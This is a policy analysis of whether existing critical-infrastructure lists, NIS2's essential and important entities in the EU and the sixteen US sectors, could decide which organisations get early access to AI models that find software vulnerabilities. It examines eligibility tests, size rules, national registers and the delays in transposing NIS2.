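# Critical-infrastructure lists as a test of who gets early access to AI cyber defense tools

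## Why early access needs a list of defenders

In 2026 AI companies began giving the models that are best at finding software flaws to selected organisations before, or instead of, the general public. The aim is to let hospitals, banks, power companies and software makers find and repair their weak points before criminals or hostile states find them. Early access means using such a model before the public can, or using a version with fewer safeguards than the public version.

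An early-access policy needs a rule for who counts as a defender. So far AI companies have mostly made that choice themselves. Another option is to use a category that governments already maintain for other purposes. The European Union's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law, covers organisations in sectors such as energy, health and banking, and the US government recognises sixteen sectors of critical infrastructure. Legislators and officials drew up both before AI tools like these existed, so it is unclear how well either would work for deciding who gets early access.

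### One skill, two uses

Almost all software contains errors. Some, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take control of it. An attacker who finds a vulnerability writes an exploit, which is code that uses the error to get in, while a defender writes a patch, which corrects it. Both start by reading code, guessing where its logic fails and testing the guess. Defenders often write exploits too, because a working exploit proves that the vulnerability is real and shows how urgent the patch is.

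This overlap makes it hard to build a model that helps only one side. When the AI company Anthropic put safeguards on a public model in June 2026, its head of product management for research told the news site Axios that the safeguards would also block some legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*).

Who should get early access became a practical question on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but started Project Glasswing to give it to a group of large technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical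 software.

### The argument for a head start

Once a flaw is found, defenders have more to do than attackers. An attacker needs only an exploit and one unpatched machine. The defender has to confirm the flaw, write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else and send it out, and then every user has to install it. Testing matters because a faulty update can itself cause disruption, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports in 2024 (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026, *Beyond Glasswing*). If both sides received the same model on the same day, attackers could use their findings while defenders were still testing patches. A head start lets defenders begin this work earlier. Ee and Kraprayoon liken the head start to an "adaptation buffer", the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its spread to everyone.

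Early access gives defenders only a short head start. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. The head start may be even shorter than that. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that OpenAI released a model that scored close to Mythos on cybersecurity benchmarks within weeks of the April announcement, and they estimate that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. A procedure that took a year to decide who is a defender would use up the whole head start.

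David Mussington, who led infrastructure security at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2024, doubts that restriction delays attackers much. In HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, he describes an experiment in which researchers took a mid-tier model that anyone can download, connected it to software that coordinates several AI agents, and ran it on the code of Google's Chrome browser. It found ten unknown vulnerabilities, two of them critical, and Google confirmed all ten. If that result generalises, withholding one company's model does little to keep attackers from getting similar capabilities. The head-start argument's case for equipping defenders early would still hold, and would be more urgent, because attackers would already have comparable tools. Mussington himself wants early access to reach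 more defenders.

Ee and Kraprayoon note that restricted release also delays useful applications, makes a developer's claims about its model hard to verify, and separates organisations that have the tool from those that do not. How fair that separation is depends almost entirely on the rule for choosing who gets access.

### Borrowing a category

Without an outside rule, the developer decides who gets early access. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. In July the European Commission, the EU's executive, objected that such programmes are often not transparent about their criteria or how they grant access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers (the people who review, repair and release open-source code) will likely need the most advanced cyber tools. No company can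 assess that many applicants individually.

Suppose instead that a developer announced that any "essential entity" under NIS2, the class of organisation that the directive supervises most strictly, could apply. An applicant could read the law to know whether it qualified, and could cite the text if the developer turned it away. Elected legislators, rather than a vendor, would decide that electricity and hospitals deserve priority. The developer would also have less room to favour its customers or whoever lobbied hardest. It has a motive to do so because, as Axios observed, selective access lets companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to release freely.

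The best argument for using the existing critical-infrastructure list may be speed, since writing a new one takes time. In July, three months after Mythos appeared, the Commission promised to set its own access criteria by the end of the year. It was still working on them in September, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

These advantages shrink if the list is long. When more organisations qualify than a developer is willing to serve, somebody must choose among them, which brings back the discretion the list was supposed to remove.

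A more basic doubt is that legislators wrote these categories to impose duties. The recitals of the European Union's NIS2, for example, refer to "the list of sectors and activities subject to cybersecurity obligations". A legislator imposing duties has to decide who should pay for precautions. It makes sense to exempt small firms that could not afford them and to include large ones freely, because regulating one more company takes nothing away from the rest. Early access is harder to extend, because Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that running Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much as running smaller models, and each additional user gives attackers another place to steal access from. Whoever allocates access should therefore ask where one more user would prevent the most harm. A small firm that the legislator rightly exempted may be exactly the one that needs help. Using the categories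 to allocate access would also give companies that once wanted to stay off a list a reason to lobby to be on it.

Singapore was an early example of a country where critical-infrastructure status brought duties but no access to the AI tool. After the Mythos announcement, its cybersecurity agency urged owners of critical infrastructure to review their risks, but a minister said the government had no access to the model and he knew of no local bank that did, Tech Wire Asia reported.

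Governments reuse designations, the official acts that place an organisation in a protected or regulated category. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, draft guidelines on the EU's AI Act would treat an AI system as high-risk infrastructure technology only if, among other conditions, the organisation deploying it already holds a particular designation. This is a precedent for reusing a designation, but a weaker one for using it to grant early access, because the high-risk label brings more obligations rather than a benefit.

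### Four tests

An eligibility list is a list or category whose members may apply for or receive early access. Whether an existing category would make a good eligibility list depends on the answers to four questions.

- Can someone check membership? A developer that receives an application has to confirm, quickly and from evidence that is hard to fake, that the applicant belongs to the category. A public register makes this easy. A general description such as "operators of important services" leaves the developer to interpret it.
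- Does membership track the harm a breach would do? Anthropic tried to measure harm directly when it enlarged Glasswing in June: for most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is close to what one wants to know, but an applicant can hardly tell from the figure whether it would qualify. A sector label is much easier to verify and much less exact.
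- Can members use the tool safely? They have to protect their access from thieves and from their own staff, and supervise what the model does on live systems. Ee and Kraprayoon stress that a hospital or utility needs people and procedures for this, which take time to build. Anthropic requires new partners to meet its security requirements before they gain access.
- Can members repair what the model finds? Discovery without repair leaves a longer list of open doors.

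The early Glasswing results show why repair needs a test of its own. Anthropic estimated that by 22 May 2026 it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to open-source maintainers, and 75 of them had been patched. The company cautioned that it was still early in the usual 90-day repair period and that it was probably missing some patches, but it also blamed an overloaded system for reporting and fixing bugs. Over three weeks, business customers using a publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. The counts are not strictly comparable, since the 530 includes only serious bugs, but Anthropic plausibly attributes the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

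Infrastructure operators, by contrast, often have trouble fixing flaws. They run equipment and software made by other companies, so they may have to wait for a supplier's patch and then may be unable to stop the machines to install it. Hospitals and utilities need their systems running all day, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that patching every flaw in those systems is disruptive and often unnecessary. These operators may get more from advice on which flaws matter and how to shield them from attack than from a model that finds more flaws.

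The four tests can therefore conflict. A rural water utility ranks high on the harm test, at least for the people who drink its water, but may rank low on safe use and repair. A security company that operates no critical infrastructure may rank very high on those two tests and also protect hundreds of utilities as customers.

A list can be over-inclusive, admitting members who do not serve its purpose, or under-inclusive, leaving out those who do. The US definition of critical infrastructure includes commercial facilities such as shopping malls, as Ee and Kraprayoon point out, so a rule that admitted all sixteen sectors would give a mall owner the same standing as a power company. Many AI agent frameworks depend on LiteLLM, an open-source package into which attackers slipped a program that stole passwords and keys. A list confined to companies that supply power, water and banking would exclude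 LiteLLM's maintainers.

### Who has proposed priority for infrastructure

In May 2025, almost a year before Glasswing, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, coined the term "differential access" for the strategy of steering cyber-capable AI towards defenders. The report proposed a "rapid response force of keystone defenders", small coalitions of AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three later became Glasswing partners.

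IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* summarises that report's framework, which has three levels. Developers should promote low-risk capabilities widely. They should manage access to medium-risk ones, giving priority to certain defenders. They should deny the most dangerous capabilities, those that match a nation-state's, to everyone except a select few. To pick the defenders, a developer first sets a goal, such as protecting a particular kind of software, and then ranks candidates by how critical they are and how securely they could use the model. Those two criteria correspond closely to the tests of harm and safe use. A developer that borrows a list works in the reverse order, starting with the group and then having to ask whether it suits the goal.

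IAPS also recommended that governments give developers incentives to put "strategic defenders" first, a group in which it included infrastructure operators, cloud providers, software developers, security firms and researchers. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt go further and propose a federal strategy under which the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director would negotiate access agreements between AI developers and infrastructure operators. They argue that the government should do this because it has classified threat intelligence and knows which systems depend on which others, while developers have little of this information. An article in War on the Rocks similarly calls for verified and logged access for qualified defenders at federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors.

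Mussington comes closest to using official US categories. He objected that Glasswing's first partners did not include the operators most exposed to attack, such as small water utilities, rural electric cooperatives and regional hospitals. (Anthropic added organisations in power, water and healthcare in June.) He proposed extending access through the sector risk management agencies. These federal bodies are legally responsible for the security of critical infrastructure and are the government's main channel to poorly resourced operators across the sixteen sectors. But he does not specify in his HSToday article whether every member of a sector should qualify, or only those that an agency picks.

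Ee and Kraprayoon suggest choosing defenders either by reach, starting with security and cloud companies that serve many customers, or by consequences, starting with energy, water, transport and communications, rather than using the sixteen sectors as they stand. A June 2026 executive order is vaguer. As quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, it has the government and developers of the most cyber-capable models work with "select trusted partners" to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

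The most developed official plan is the European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which the Commission committed to writing a "Blueprint" for access with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The plan calls for separate criteria for EU institutions, national authorities, infrastructure operators, cybersecurity providers and researchers, and for a description of how to identify each group. The Blueprint will be guidance, and the Commission says it will place no new obligations on AI providers. The plan describes NIS2 as part of the EU's framework for securing critical sectors but does not make NIS2 status the criterion for access.

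No published proposal appears to fully explain how to use a statutory list to decide who gets early access, including who would confirm that the list covers an applicant and who would choose among applicants if too many qualify.

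## How the EU's NIS2 directive decides who is covered

NIS2, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), sets out a test that organisations mostly apply to themselves, and national authorities build their lists from the results. The directive itself does not name any organisations. An organisation is covered if it does one of the listed activities and is big enough, or if it falls under one of several exceptions that bring in small organisations. A further rule sorts covered organisations into essential and important entities.

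Each of the EU's 27 member states must write a directive into national law, a step called transposition, before it binds companies there. A developer that opened early access to "essential entities" would therefore rely on 27 national versions of the same test, some of which do not exist yet.

### The sectors

The directive's two annexes list 18 sectors. Annex I, "sectors of high criticality", lists 11: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, IT services for businesses, public administration and space. Annex II, "other critical sectors", lists seven: postal and courier services, waste management, chemicals, food, manufacturing, digital providers and research.

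NIS2 divides each listed sector into types of entity, usually defined by reference to another EU law, and covers only organisations that fit one of them. The banking sector includes only credit institutions, so an insurer does not qualify. The manufacturing sector includes only makers of medical devices, electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, vehicles and other transport equipment, so a clothing factory does not qualify. A company that distributes drinking water as a minor part of a business in other goods is also excluded.

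This precision makes membership easier to check, but some entries cover more than their drafters probably intended. Annex I includes electricity "producers" and sets no minimum output, so, read literally, it may cover a furniture maker with 80 staff and rooftop solar panels.

The more serious problem for early access is that neither annex lists companies that write software for others to run, though such a company can qualify if it also does something listed, such as operating a cloud service. Annex I does include managed service providers and managed security service providers, which run or protect other companies' systems. A security firm can therefore qualify while the company that wrote the software its customers depend on may not, even though that company would have to write the patch.

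### The size threshold

NIS2 generally applies to medium-sized and larger organisations. It takes its size classes from the *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003*, which defines small and medium-sized enterprises for EU policies such as research funding and state aid. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and either an annual turnover or a balance-sheet total (the value of everything it owns) of at most €10 million. A medium-sized enterprise is larger than that but has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance-sheet total of at most €43 million.

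The "or" in these definitions is easy to misread. A company with fewer than 50 staff stays small as long as one of its two financial figures is within the €10 million limit. So an organisation of a listed type passes the size test if

- it has at least 50 staff, or
- its turnover and its balance-sheet total are both above €10 million.

Here is the test applied to three invented firms, all of them independent and all in Annex I sectors.

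| Firm | Staff | Turnover | Balance sheet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | 400 | €90m | €120m | Essential entity |
| Water supplier | 18 | €4m | €9m | Outside NIS2 |
| Wind farm company | 12 | €14m | €60m | Important entity |

The hospital group meets the size threshold on staff numbers alone. The water supplier is below every limit, so it isn't covered unless an exception applies. The wind farm company has only a dozen employees, but its turbines are expensive, and its turnover and balance sheet are both above €10 million. It counts as medium-sized rather than large because its turnover is below €50 million, even though its balance sheet is above €43 million. If electricity prices collapsed and its turnover settled at €8 million, it would count as small and no longer be covered, even though its turbines and the computers controlling them hadn't changed.

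Staff numbers are full-time equivalents over a year, so two half-time workers count as one, and apprentices are not counted. A company that crosses a size limit changes class only after staying past it for two consecutive accounting periods. This keeps regulated firms from moving in and out of the law every year, but it is a long wait for an AI defense tool whose head start may last only months.

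NIS2 uses size because the previous directive, from 2016, left each member state to identify the operators of essential services itself, and the results varied widely. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals to NIS2 that they wanted a uniform criterion to end those differences and give companies legal certainty. Size does that fairly well because it is easy to determine, but it is a much poorer guide to harm. The invented water supplier is the only one of the three firms that fails the size test, even though an attack on it could leave a town without safe drinking water.

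NIS2's size threshold comes from a definition of small enterprises that EU policymakers wrote largely so that they could direct help to those firms. An early-access rule based on NIS2 would instead use the definition to withhold help from them.

### Owners and subsidiaries

A company's size often depends on other enterprises' figures as well as its own. If another enterprise holds at least 25% of the company's capital or votes without controlling it, the two are "partner" enterprises, and the company adds a proportional share of the other's staff, turnover and assets to its own. If the other enterprise holds a majority of the votes or controls the company in some other way, the two are "linked", and the company adds all of the other's figures. The same rules apply to businesses in which the company itself holds a stake.

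Suppose an industrial group with 200 staff, a turnover of €60 million and a balance sheet of €50 million buys shares in the water supplier, and neither has any other relevant owners or holdings.

| Group's stake | Staff counted | Turnover counted | Balance sheet counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | €4m | €9m | Outside NIS2 |
| 40% | 18 + 80 = 98 | €4m + €24m = €28m | €9m + €20m = €29m | Important entity |
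| 60% | 18 + 200 = 218 | €4m + €60m = €64m | €9m + €50m = €59m | Essential entity |

With a 60% stake, the combined staff is still under 250, but both financial figures exceed the limits for a medium-sized enterprise. The supplier moves from no obligations to the strictest class, although its pumps, its software and the number of people who drink its water haven't changed, and a successful attack would do the same harm in all three rows. A legislator can defend the different treatment because a supplier with a rich parent company can afford better security, and the parent might also help it use an AI tool safely.

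A venture capital company, a university or an institutional investor can own 25% or more of a company without counting as a partner, provided it does not control the company. The 2003 recommendation also says that a company is generally not a small or medium-sized enterprise if public bodies control 25% or more of it. NIS2 does not apply that rule, so a small water supplier does not become large just because the town owns it.

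According to the recitals, a member state may also leave out a company that would be too small on its own figures, if the company is independent of its group in the services it provides and in the networks and systems it uses to provide them. One country could therefore exempt the 60%-owned supplier while its neighbour classed an identical one as essential.

### Organisations that qualify at any size

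The size test does not apply to some types of organisation. NIS2 covers all providers of public telecommunications networks and services, and all trust service providers, which issue things like electronic signatures and website certificates. It also covers all registries that run top-level domains such as .de, and all DNS service providers, whose servers translate website names into numerical addresses. Many other services stop working when these fail, even if the organisations running them are small. The directive also applies to companies that register domain names for customers, central government bodies, and operators that a member state has individually identified as critical entities under the separate Critical Entities Resilience (CER) directive. Regional government bodies are covered if a risk assessment finds that disrupting their services could have a significant impact on critical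 activities.

Small organisations of a listed type can also get in on grounds of harm, if

- they are the only provider in a member state of a service essential to critical social or economic activities,
- disruption of their service could significantly affect public safety, public security or public health,
- disruption could create a significant systemic risk, especially across borders, or
- they have a specific importance, nationally or regionally, for their sector or for others that depend on it.

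These grounds are the part of NIS2 most relevant to allocating early access. The water supplier might qualify under public health, or because its region has no other source. However, an applicant cannot settle the matter from its accounts, because somebody has to judge how significant the impact would be, and the directive leaves member states to identify such organisations. The size rule was supposed to remove national discretion, but member states still have it over small operators, whose case for early access depends on it most.

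Member states may also add local governments and educational institutions. The Netherlands added municipalities, which must register with its National Cyber Security Centre, according to Gemeente.nu's *Cyberbeveiligingswet van kracht* (2026). A municipality in a country that did not use this option may not be covered by NIS2.

NIS2 excludes some public bodies, however important they are. The directive does not apply to those that work in national security, defence or law enforcement, and its definition of public administration leaves out courts, parliaments and central banks. These exclusions make sense for a regulator, because such bodies usually answer to other rules. But a developer that relied on NIS2 alone would treat a regional parcel company with 60 staff as eligible for early access, but not a central bank.

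### Essential or important

Article 3 of the directive sorts the organisations that pass. The essential entities are

- organisations in Annex I sectors that exceed the limits for medium-sized enterprises,
- top-level domain registries, DNS service providers and "qualified" trust service providers (those with a recognised higher status), at any size,
- public telecommunications providers that are medium-sized or larger,
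- central government bodies,
- critical entities under the CER directive, and
- organisations that a member state has identified as essential on the grounds of harm above.

A state may also classify the operators it identified under the 2016 directive as essential entities. Every other organisation of a listed type that falls under NIS2 is an important entity. That includes medium-sized organisations in most Annex I sectors and nearly all organisations in Annex II sectors, however large.

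Even a DNS company with two employees is essential. Vehicle manufacturing is in Annex II, so a carmaker with 100,000 employees is only important unless it also runs an Annex I business or its government designates it as essential. According to the recitals, the two classes reflect both how critical an organisation is and its size, and the difference in supervision should balance risk against administrative burden. That is a sensible basis for deciding how often to inspect an organisation, but a developer that admitted only essential entities to keep numbers down would exclude almost every food producer, chemical company and maker of industrial machinery in the EU, as well as the invented wind farm.

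### How members become known

In most cases, a company must work out for itself whether NIS2 applies, by checking its sector against the directive's annexes and its size against the thresholds, and register if it does. In December 2026, WKÖ (2026), Austria's federal economic chamber, joined the new national cybersecurity office in urging companies to check whether the law applied to them before registration closed on 4 January 2027. It offered an online guide and warned of financial penalties.

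The directive gave member states until 17 April 2025 to list their essential and important entities, and requires them to review the list at least every two years. Organisations must supply their name, address, contact details, IP ranges (the internet addresses they use), sector and the member states where they provide services, and must report any change within two weeks. In principle, each national authority should therefore have a fairly current record that it could use to check an applicant's claim.

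National authorities share little of this information outside their own country. They send the Commission the number of entities in each sector, with some extra detail about those that states identified individually. Until April 2025, the Commission could also ask for the names of the individually identified entities, but authorities could decline. ENISA keeps a registry of certain digital businesses that often work across borders, such as cloud and DNS providers, but there is no single EU list of names for all 18 sectors.

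NIS2 does not require states to publish their lists, so each state decides whether to make its list public. One argument against publishing a full register is that attackers could use the IP ranges and security contacts of important organisations. The registration figures available for Germany and the Netherlands are only totals, so a developer cannot use them to check whether a particular applicant is listed.

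In Germany, 20,141 entities had registered with the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) a year after the national law took effect, according to *Ein Jahr NIS-2* (Löw, 2026), published on 4 December. Entities that have missed their duty to register face fines, though it is hard to say how many there are. Reports in July described a gap in registrations, but *Doch keine NIS2-Registrierungslücke; Kuriose Änderung am KRITIS-Dachgesetz* (Born, 2026) said in August that the gap seemed to have existed only on paper. Such disputes are likely under self-assessment, because when fewer companies register than expected, the register alone cannot show whether some are ignoring the law or the estimate was too high.

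The Dutch gap looks more solid, at least at the start. On the evening of 13 August 2026, two days before the national law took effect, the register held 2,942 organisations, out of the 8,000 to 10,000 that the law covers, as Monterie (2026), in *Helft organisaties mist deadline registratie Cyberbeveiligingswet (NIS2)*, reported. That is between 29% and 37%. By 7 September about 750 healthcare organisations had registered, which Wilman (2026), in *750 zorgorganisaties voldoen aan verplichte registratie onder cyberwet*, judged to be well short of all those with a duty to do so. Had a developer used the Dutch register as an eligibility list that summer, it would have turned away most of the organisations the law was written for. (The prospect of early access might have persuaded some of them to register sooner.)

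France expects 15,000 to 18,000 covered organisations, up from about 500 under its existing rules, according to *Cybersécurité* (2026), a report by the French parliamentary television channel LCP. A complete EU-wide count of registered entities is impossible until every country has a working register. But the German registrations and the Dutch and French estimates add up to roughly 43,000 to 48,000 organisations, several hundred times the number with which Anthropic started Project Glasswing. Even with a completely accurate NIS2 list, a developer would have to choose among applicants, and the directive doesn't rank them beyond the two classes.

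Being on the list also doesn't show that a company is trustworthy. The Russian security company Kaspersky registered with the BSI as a "very important entity", the German equivalent of an essential entity, according to Telecompaper's *Kaspersky Labs registers with German BSI for NIS2 compliance*. The registration is valid throughout the EU and means that Kaspersky has accepted duties under the law, but an American developer might still refuse to give it a model that finds unknown flaws in Western software. Regulators have no reason to keep such a company off the list, because they want risky companies under supervision.

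### National laws in late 2026

Member states had until 17 October 2024 to transpose NIS2, and many were late. The Commission took action against 19 of them in May 2025, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors* (2025). On 8 July 2026, more than 20 months after the deadline, it referred Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice. It asked the court for lump-sum fines and daily penalties until they comply, according to MLex's *NIS2 transposition failures by four countries are referred to top EU court* (2026). The Commission had sent the four countries its first formal letters in November 2024, over a year and a half before the referral.

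The Dutch law took effect on 15 August, five weeks after the referral. In France, the National Assembly passed a bill on 17 November by 464 votes to 64, but deputies and senators still had to agree on a common text. Even after that, French organisations would comply gradually, with a target of the end of 2028 (Musset, 2026, *Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations*). Ireland's law was still a draft bill at the time of the referral (Law Society of Ireland, 2026, *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill*).

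### The proposal to amend NIS2

On 20 January 2026, while some countries were still transposing the directive, the European Commission proposed amending it. The *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* aims to simplify compliance, and several of its amendments would change which entities are on the list or which class they are in.

The biggest change to the size classes is a new class for "small mid-caps", companies just above medium size. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) defines them as having fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance-sheet total under a separate limit. Under the proposal, small mid-caps in Annex I sectors would generally be important entities. The invented hospital group, with 400 staff and a turnover of €90 million,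 would therefore move down from essential to important. It would benefit from lighter supervision, but if early access depended on being an essential entity, it would lose its eligibility.

Other amendments move the outer boundary:

- DNS service providers would have to meet the ordinary size threshold, so the two-person DNS company would drop out.
- Electricity producers would need a total generating capacity above 1 megawatt, which would release most businesses with a few solar panels.
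- Providers of the EU's digital identity wallets, which let people and businesses prove who they are online, would count as essential at any size.
- All operators of undersea data cables would come under the directive, including private ones that it does not reach today.
- Owners and operators of transport infrastructure that a separate proposal identifies as strategically important for both civilian and military use would be essential at any size.

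Exempting small DNS providers would help the Commission toward its goal of cutting administrative costs by 35% for small and medium-sized companies, but a breach of the providers' servers would be just as harmful.

The proposal would also have ENISA keep a registry of all essential and important entities, using data that national authorities would have to forward. This would be the first single list of names for the whole Union. As drafted, the registry is for supervisors. ENISA would let national authorities look up certain entries, mainly digital businesses and airlines, and would protect confidential information. The text gives AI developers no right to consult the registry. A later amendment or agreement could perhaps let ENISA tell them only whether an applicant is listed, which would reveal much less than opening the registry.

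The proposed changes need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. Countries would then have 12 months to write them into national law. The existing directive also requires the Commission to report by 17 October 2027 on how relevant the size classes and sectors are to the economy and society, so coverage may change again.

### One test, different lists

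Not every EU country has written NIS2 into national law, which makes it hard for a developer that wants an EU-wide rule to decide what to accept as proof that an applicant qualifies. If it requires national registration, a large German hospital can apply today, but an equally large French one may have no registration to show because the French parliament has not finished the law. Under current rules, France regulates about 500 organisations and Germany has registered 20,141, a gap far larger than any difference in how much infrastructure the two countries have worth defending.

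The developer could instead apply the directive's text and ignore national registers. The French hospital would then qualify on the same terms as the German one. But no authority would have confirmed that either hospital is covered, and the developer would have to check ownership structures, accounts and activities in up to 27 countries. It would also have no good way to handle small organisations that qualify because of the harm their disruption would cause, since member states decide which ones those are.

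A mixed rule, which would accept registration where it exists and use the directive's text elsewhere, seems the fairest of the three. Organisations in countries that are late to implement the directive would be eligible until their governments catch up, though the checks on them would be weaker. Some differences between countries would remain. Municipalities would qualify in the Netherlands but not in some other countries, and a subsidiary's eligibility would depend on how its country counts the parent company.

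Full transposition would not make the lists identical either, because NIS2 sets a minimum and Article 5 lets states keep or adopt rules that ensure a higher level of cybersecurity. The uniform size rule has probably narrowed the differences that caused problems under the 2016 directive, since a company with 400 staff in a listed sector should be classified the same way in every country that has transposed the law. The rule has done less for organisations near the threshold, and the January proposal could bring back differences for larger ones. If countries transposed the proposal as unevenly as they did the original, the hospital group would for a time be essential in one country and important in another.

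## The sixteen US critical infrastructure sectors

In the United States, a statute defines critical infrastructure in one sentence, and presidential directives divide it into sixteen sectors. The country has no general procedure like the NIS2 test for determining whether a company belongs to one of them.

### The definition and the directives

Congress defined critical infrastructure shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in what is now section 5195c(e) of title 42 of the US Code. The term means "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual", so vital to the country that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety. The definition applies only to its own section, according to the official text on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site. But other laws frequently borrow it, according to the Congressional Research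 Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), so in practice it is the general definition.

The statutory definition is strict if read literally. Closing one hospital, for example, would hurt many people without debilitating the nation. The definition also applies to systems and assets, whereas early access goes to organisations. An electricity company might own one substation whose loss would black out a region and two hundred whose loss would not. The first substation is probably critical infrastructure, but the statute has no rule for whether that makes the whole company critical.

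The sixteen sectors come from the White House. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 21 of 2013 designated them, and Security Magazine's *Critical infrastructure sector battles growing variety of security threats* lists them:

- energy
- nuclear power and materials
- dams
- water and wastewater
- transportation
- communications
- information technology
- financial services
- healthcare and public health
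- emergency services
- food and agriculture
- chemicals
- critical manufacturing
- the defense industrial base
- government facilities
- commercial facilities

On 30 April 2024, President Biden replaced the 2013 directive with National Security Memorandum 22, or NSM-22 (Congressional Research Service, *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, 2024). The memorandum kept all sixteen sectors and gave CISA the title of National Coordinator.

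In January 2025, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements* noted that it was uncertain whether NSM-22 would survive the change of president. That March, President Trump ordered state and local governments to take on more responsibility for resilience and told the national security adviser to write policies to carry this out. A year later, the Congressional Research Service found that those policies were still not available. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) cancelled two older directives by name, but not NSM-22. This is weak evidence that NSM-22 remains in force, because the memorandum deals with the government's own national security computers.

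Later usage is better evidence of whether NSM-22 is in force. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes a CISA official who in November 2026 still called the agency the national coordinator for critical infrastructure. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, published after July 2026, also counts sixteen sectors. NSM-22 therefore appears to be in force, and the list of sectors has not changed since 2013.

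### Who belongs to a sector

A European company can work out for itself whether NIS2 covers it, but an American company has no form to fill in to find out whether it is in the information technology sector, and no office has a duty to tell it. The US government keeps no general register of the companies in each sector.

The sectors are also very broad. A 1998 directive from President Clinton limited critical infrastructure to systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government". A later description by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), quoted in Security Magazine, includes "the stores we shop in". An issue brief from Auburn University (2025) argues that thirty years of broadening have made the term much less useful for setting priorities, and that nobody has a consistent understanding of which businesses it includes.

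DHS once tried to inventory the country's critical infrastructure by asking the states to nominate important assets. Its National Asset Database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006. The department's inspector general found that it included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear power plants and dams. The states also counted assets differently. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered subway stations individually. The inspector general found no assurance that the database included the truly critical assets, so it could have omitted some of them while listing unimportant ones.

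In 2007 Congress ordered quality controls and a separate classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for the nation or a region. That list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, the Congressional Research Service reports. Some states had stopped nominating assets because of the cost or because they could not model what a failure would do. Even a perfect version would be awkward for an AI developer, which could not read a classified list and would then have to work out who operates each asset. (The government has also planned shorter lists of organisations, such as the non-public list of "systemically important entities" under NSM-22.)

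Two organisations show how uncertain sector membership can be. The first is a hypothetical company with 25 staff and $5 million in revenue that writes the software 300 small water utilities use to control their pumps remotely. It supplies no water, so a narrow reading puts it outside the water sector. It could belong to information technology, but if that sector includes everyone who writes software, it also includes makers of mobile games. The statutory definition doesn't settle the matter. Losing one small utility would not debilitate the country, but an attacker who broke into the company's software might reach all 300, and someone would have to judge whether that would be debilitating.

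The second organisation, Anthropic, makes software, so on a plain reading it is already in the information technology sector. Yet two former officials who spoke to CyberScoop described its inclusion as still to come. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects the government eventually to designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic as critical infrastructure. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary at DHS, thinks frontier models will one day be added through a new sector or an existing one such as information technology. The two may have meant formal designation rather than ordinary membership of a sector, but the sector system has no clear line between them. A small supplier of pump software has little hope of proving that it is included if former officials can speak of one of the world's best-known software companies as not yet included.

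The vagueness matters less for the system's original purpose. Most activity within the sectors is voluntary cooperation, and an agency warning companies about an attack loses little if a few extra companies join the call. An eligibility list needs a clearer boundary because a developer must be able to refuse some applicants.

### What belonging brings

Each sector has a sector risk management agency as its contact in the federal government. CISA has this role for eight sectors. The others usually have an agency that already knows the industry, such as the Department of Energy for energy, the Treasury for financial services and the Environmental Protection Agency for water.

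Many sectors also have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which collects threat reports and passes them on to members. A company that voluntarily reports an incident to CISA can have the details protected from public disclosure. According to CyberScoop, designation also gives access to federal services, often free, including help during an incident, security software and real-time threat intelligence.

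This is the closest existing parallel to early access, since the government already uses critical-infrastructure status to decide who gets help with cyber defense. But the status mostly places a company in a group that agencies prioritize, and doesn't entitle the company to any particular service. Kolasky also warned that the sixteen sectors are "all over the place" in how they function, so a developer that asked each agency to recommend defenders would probably get good answers from some and very little from others.

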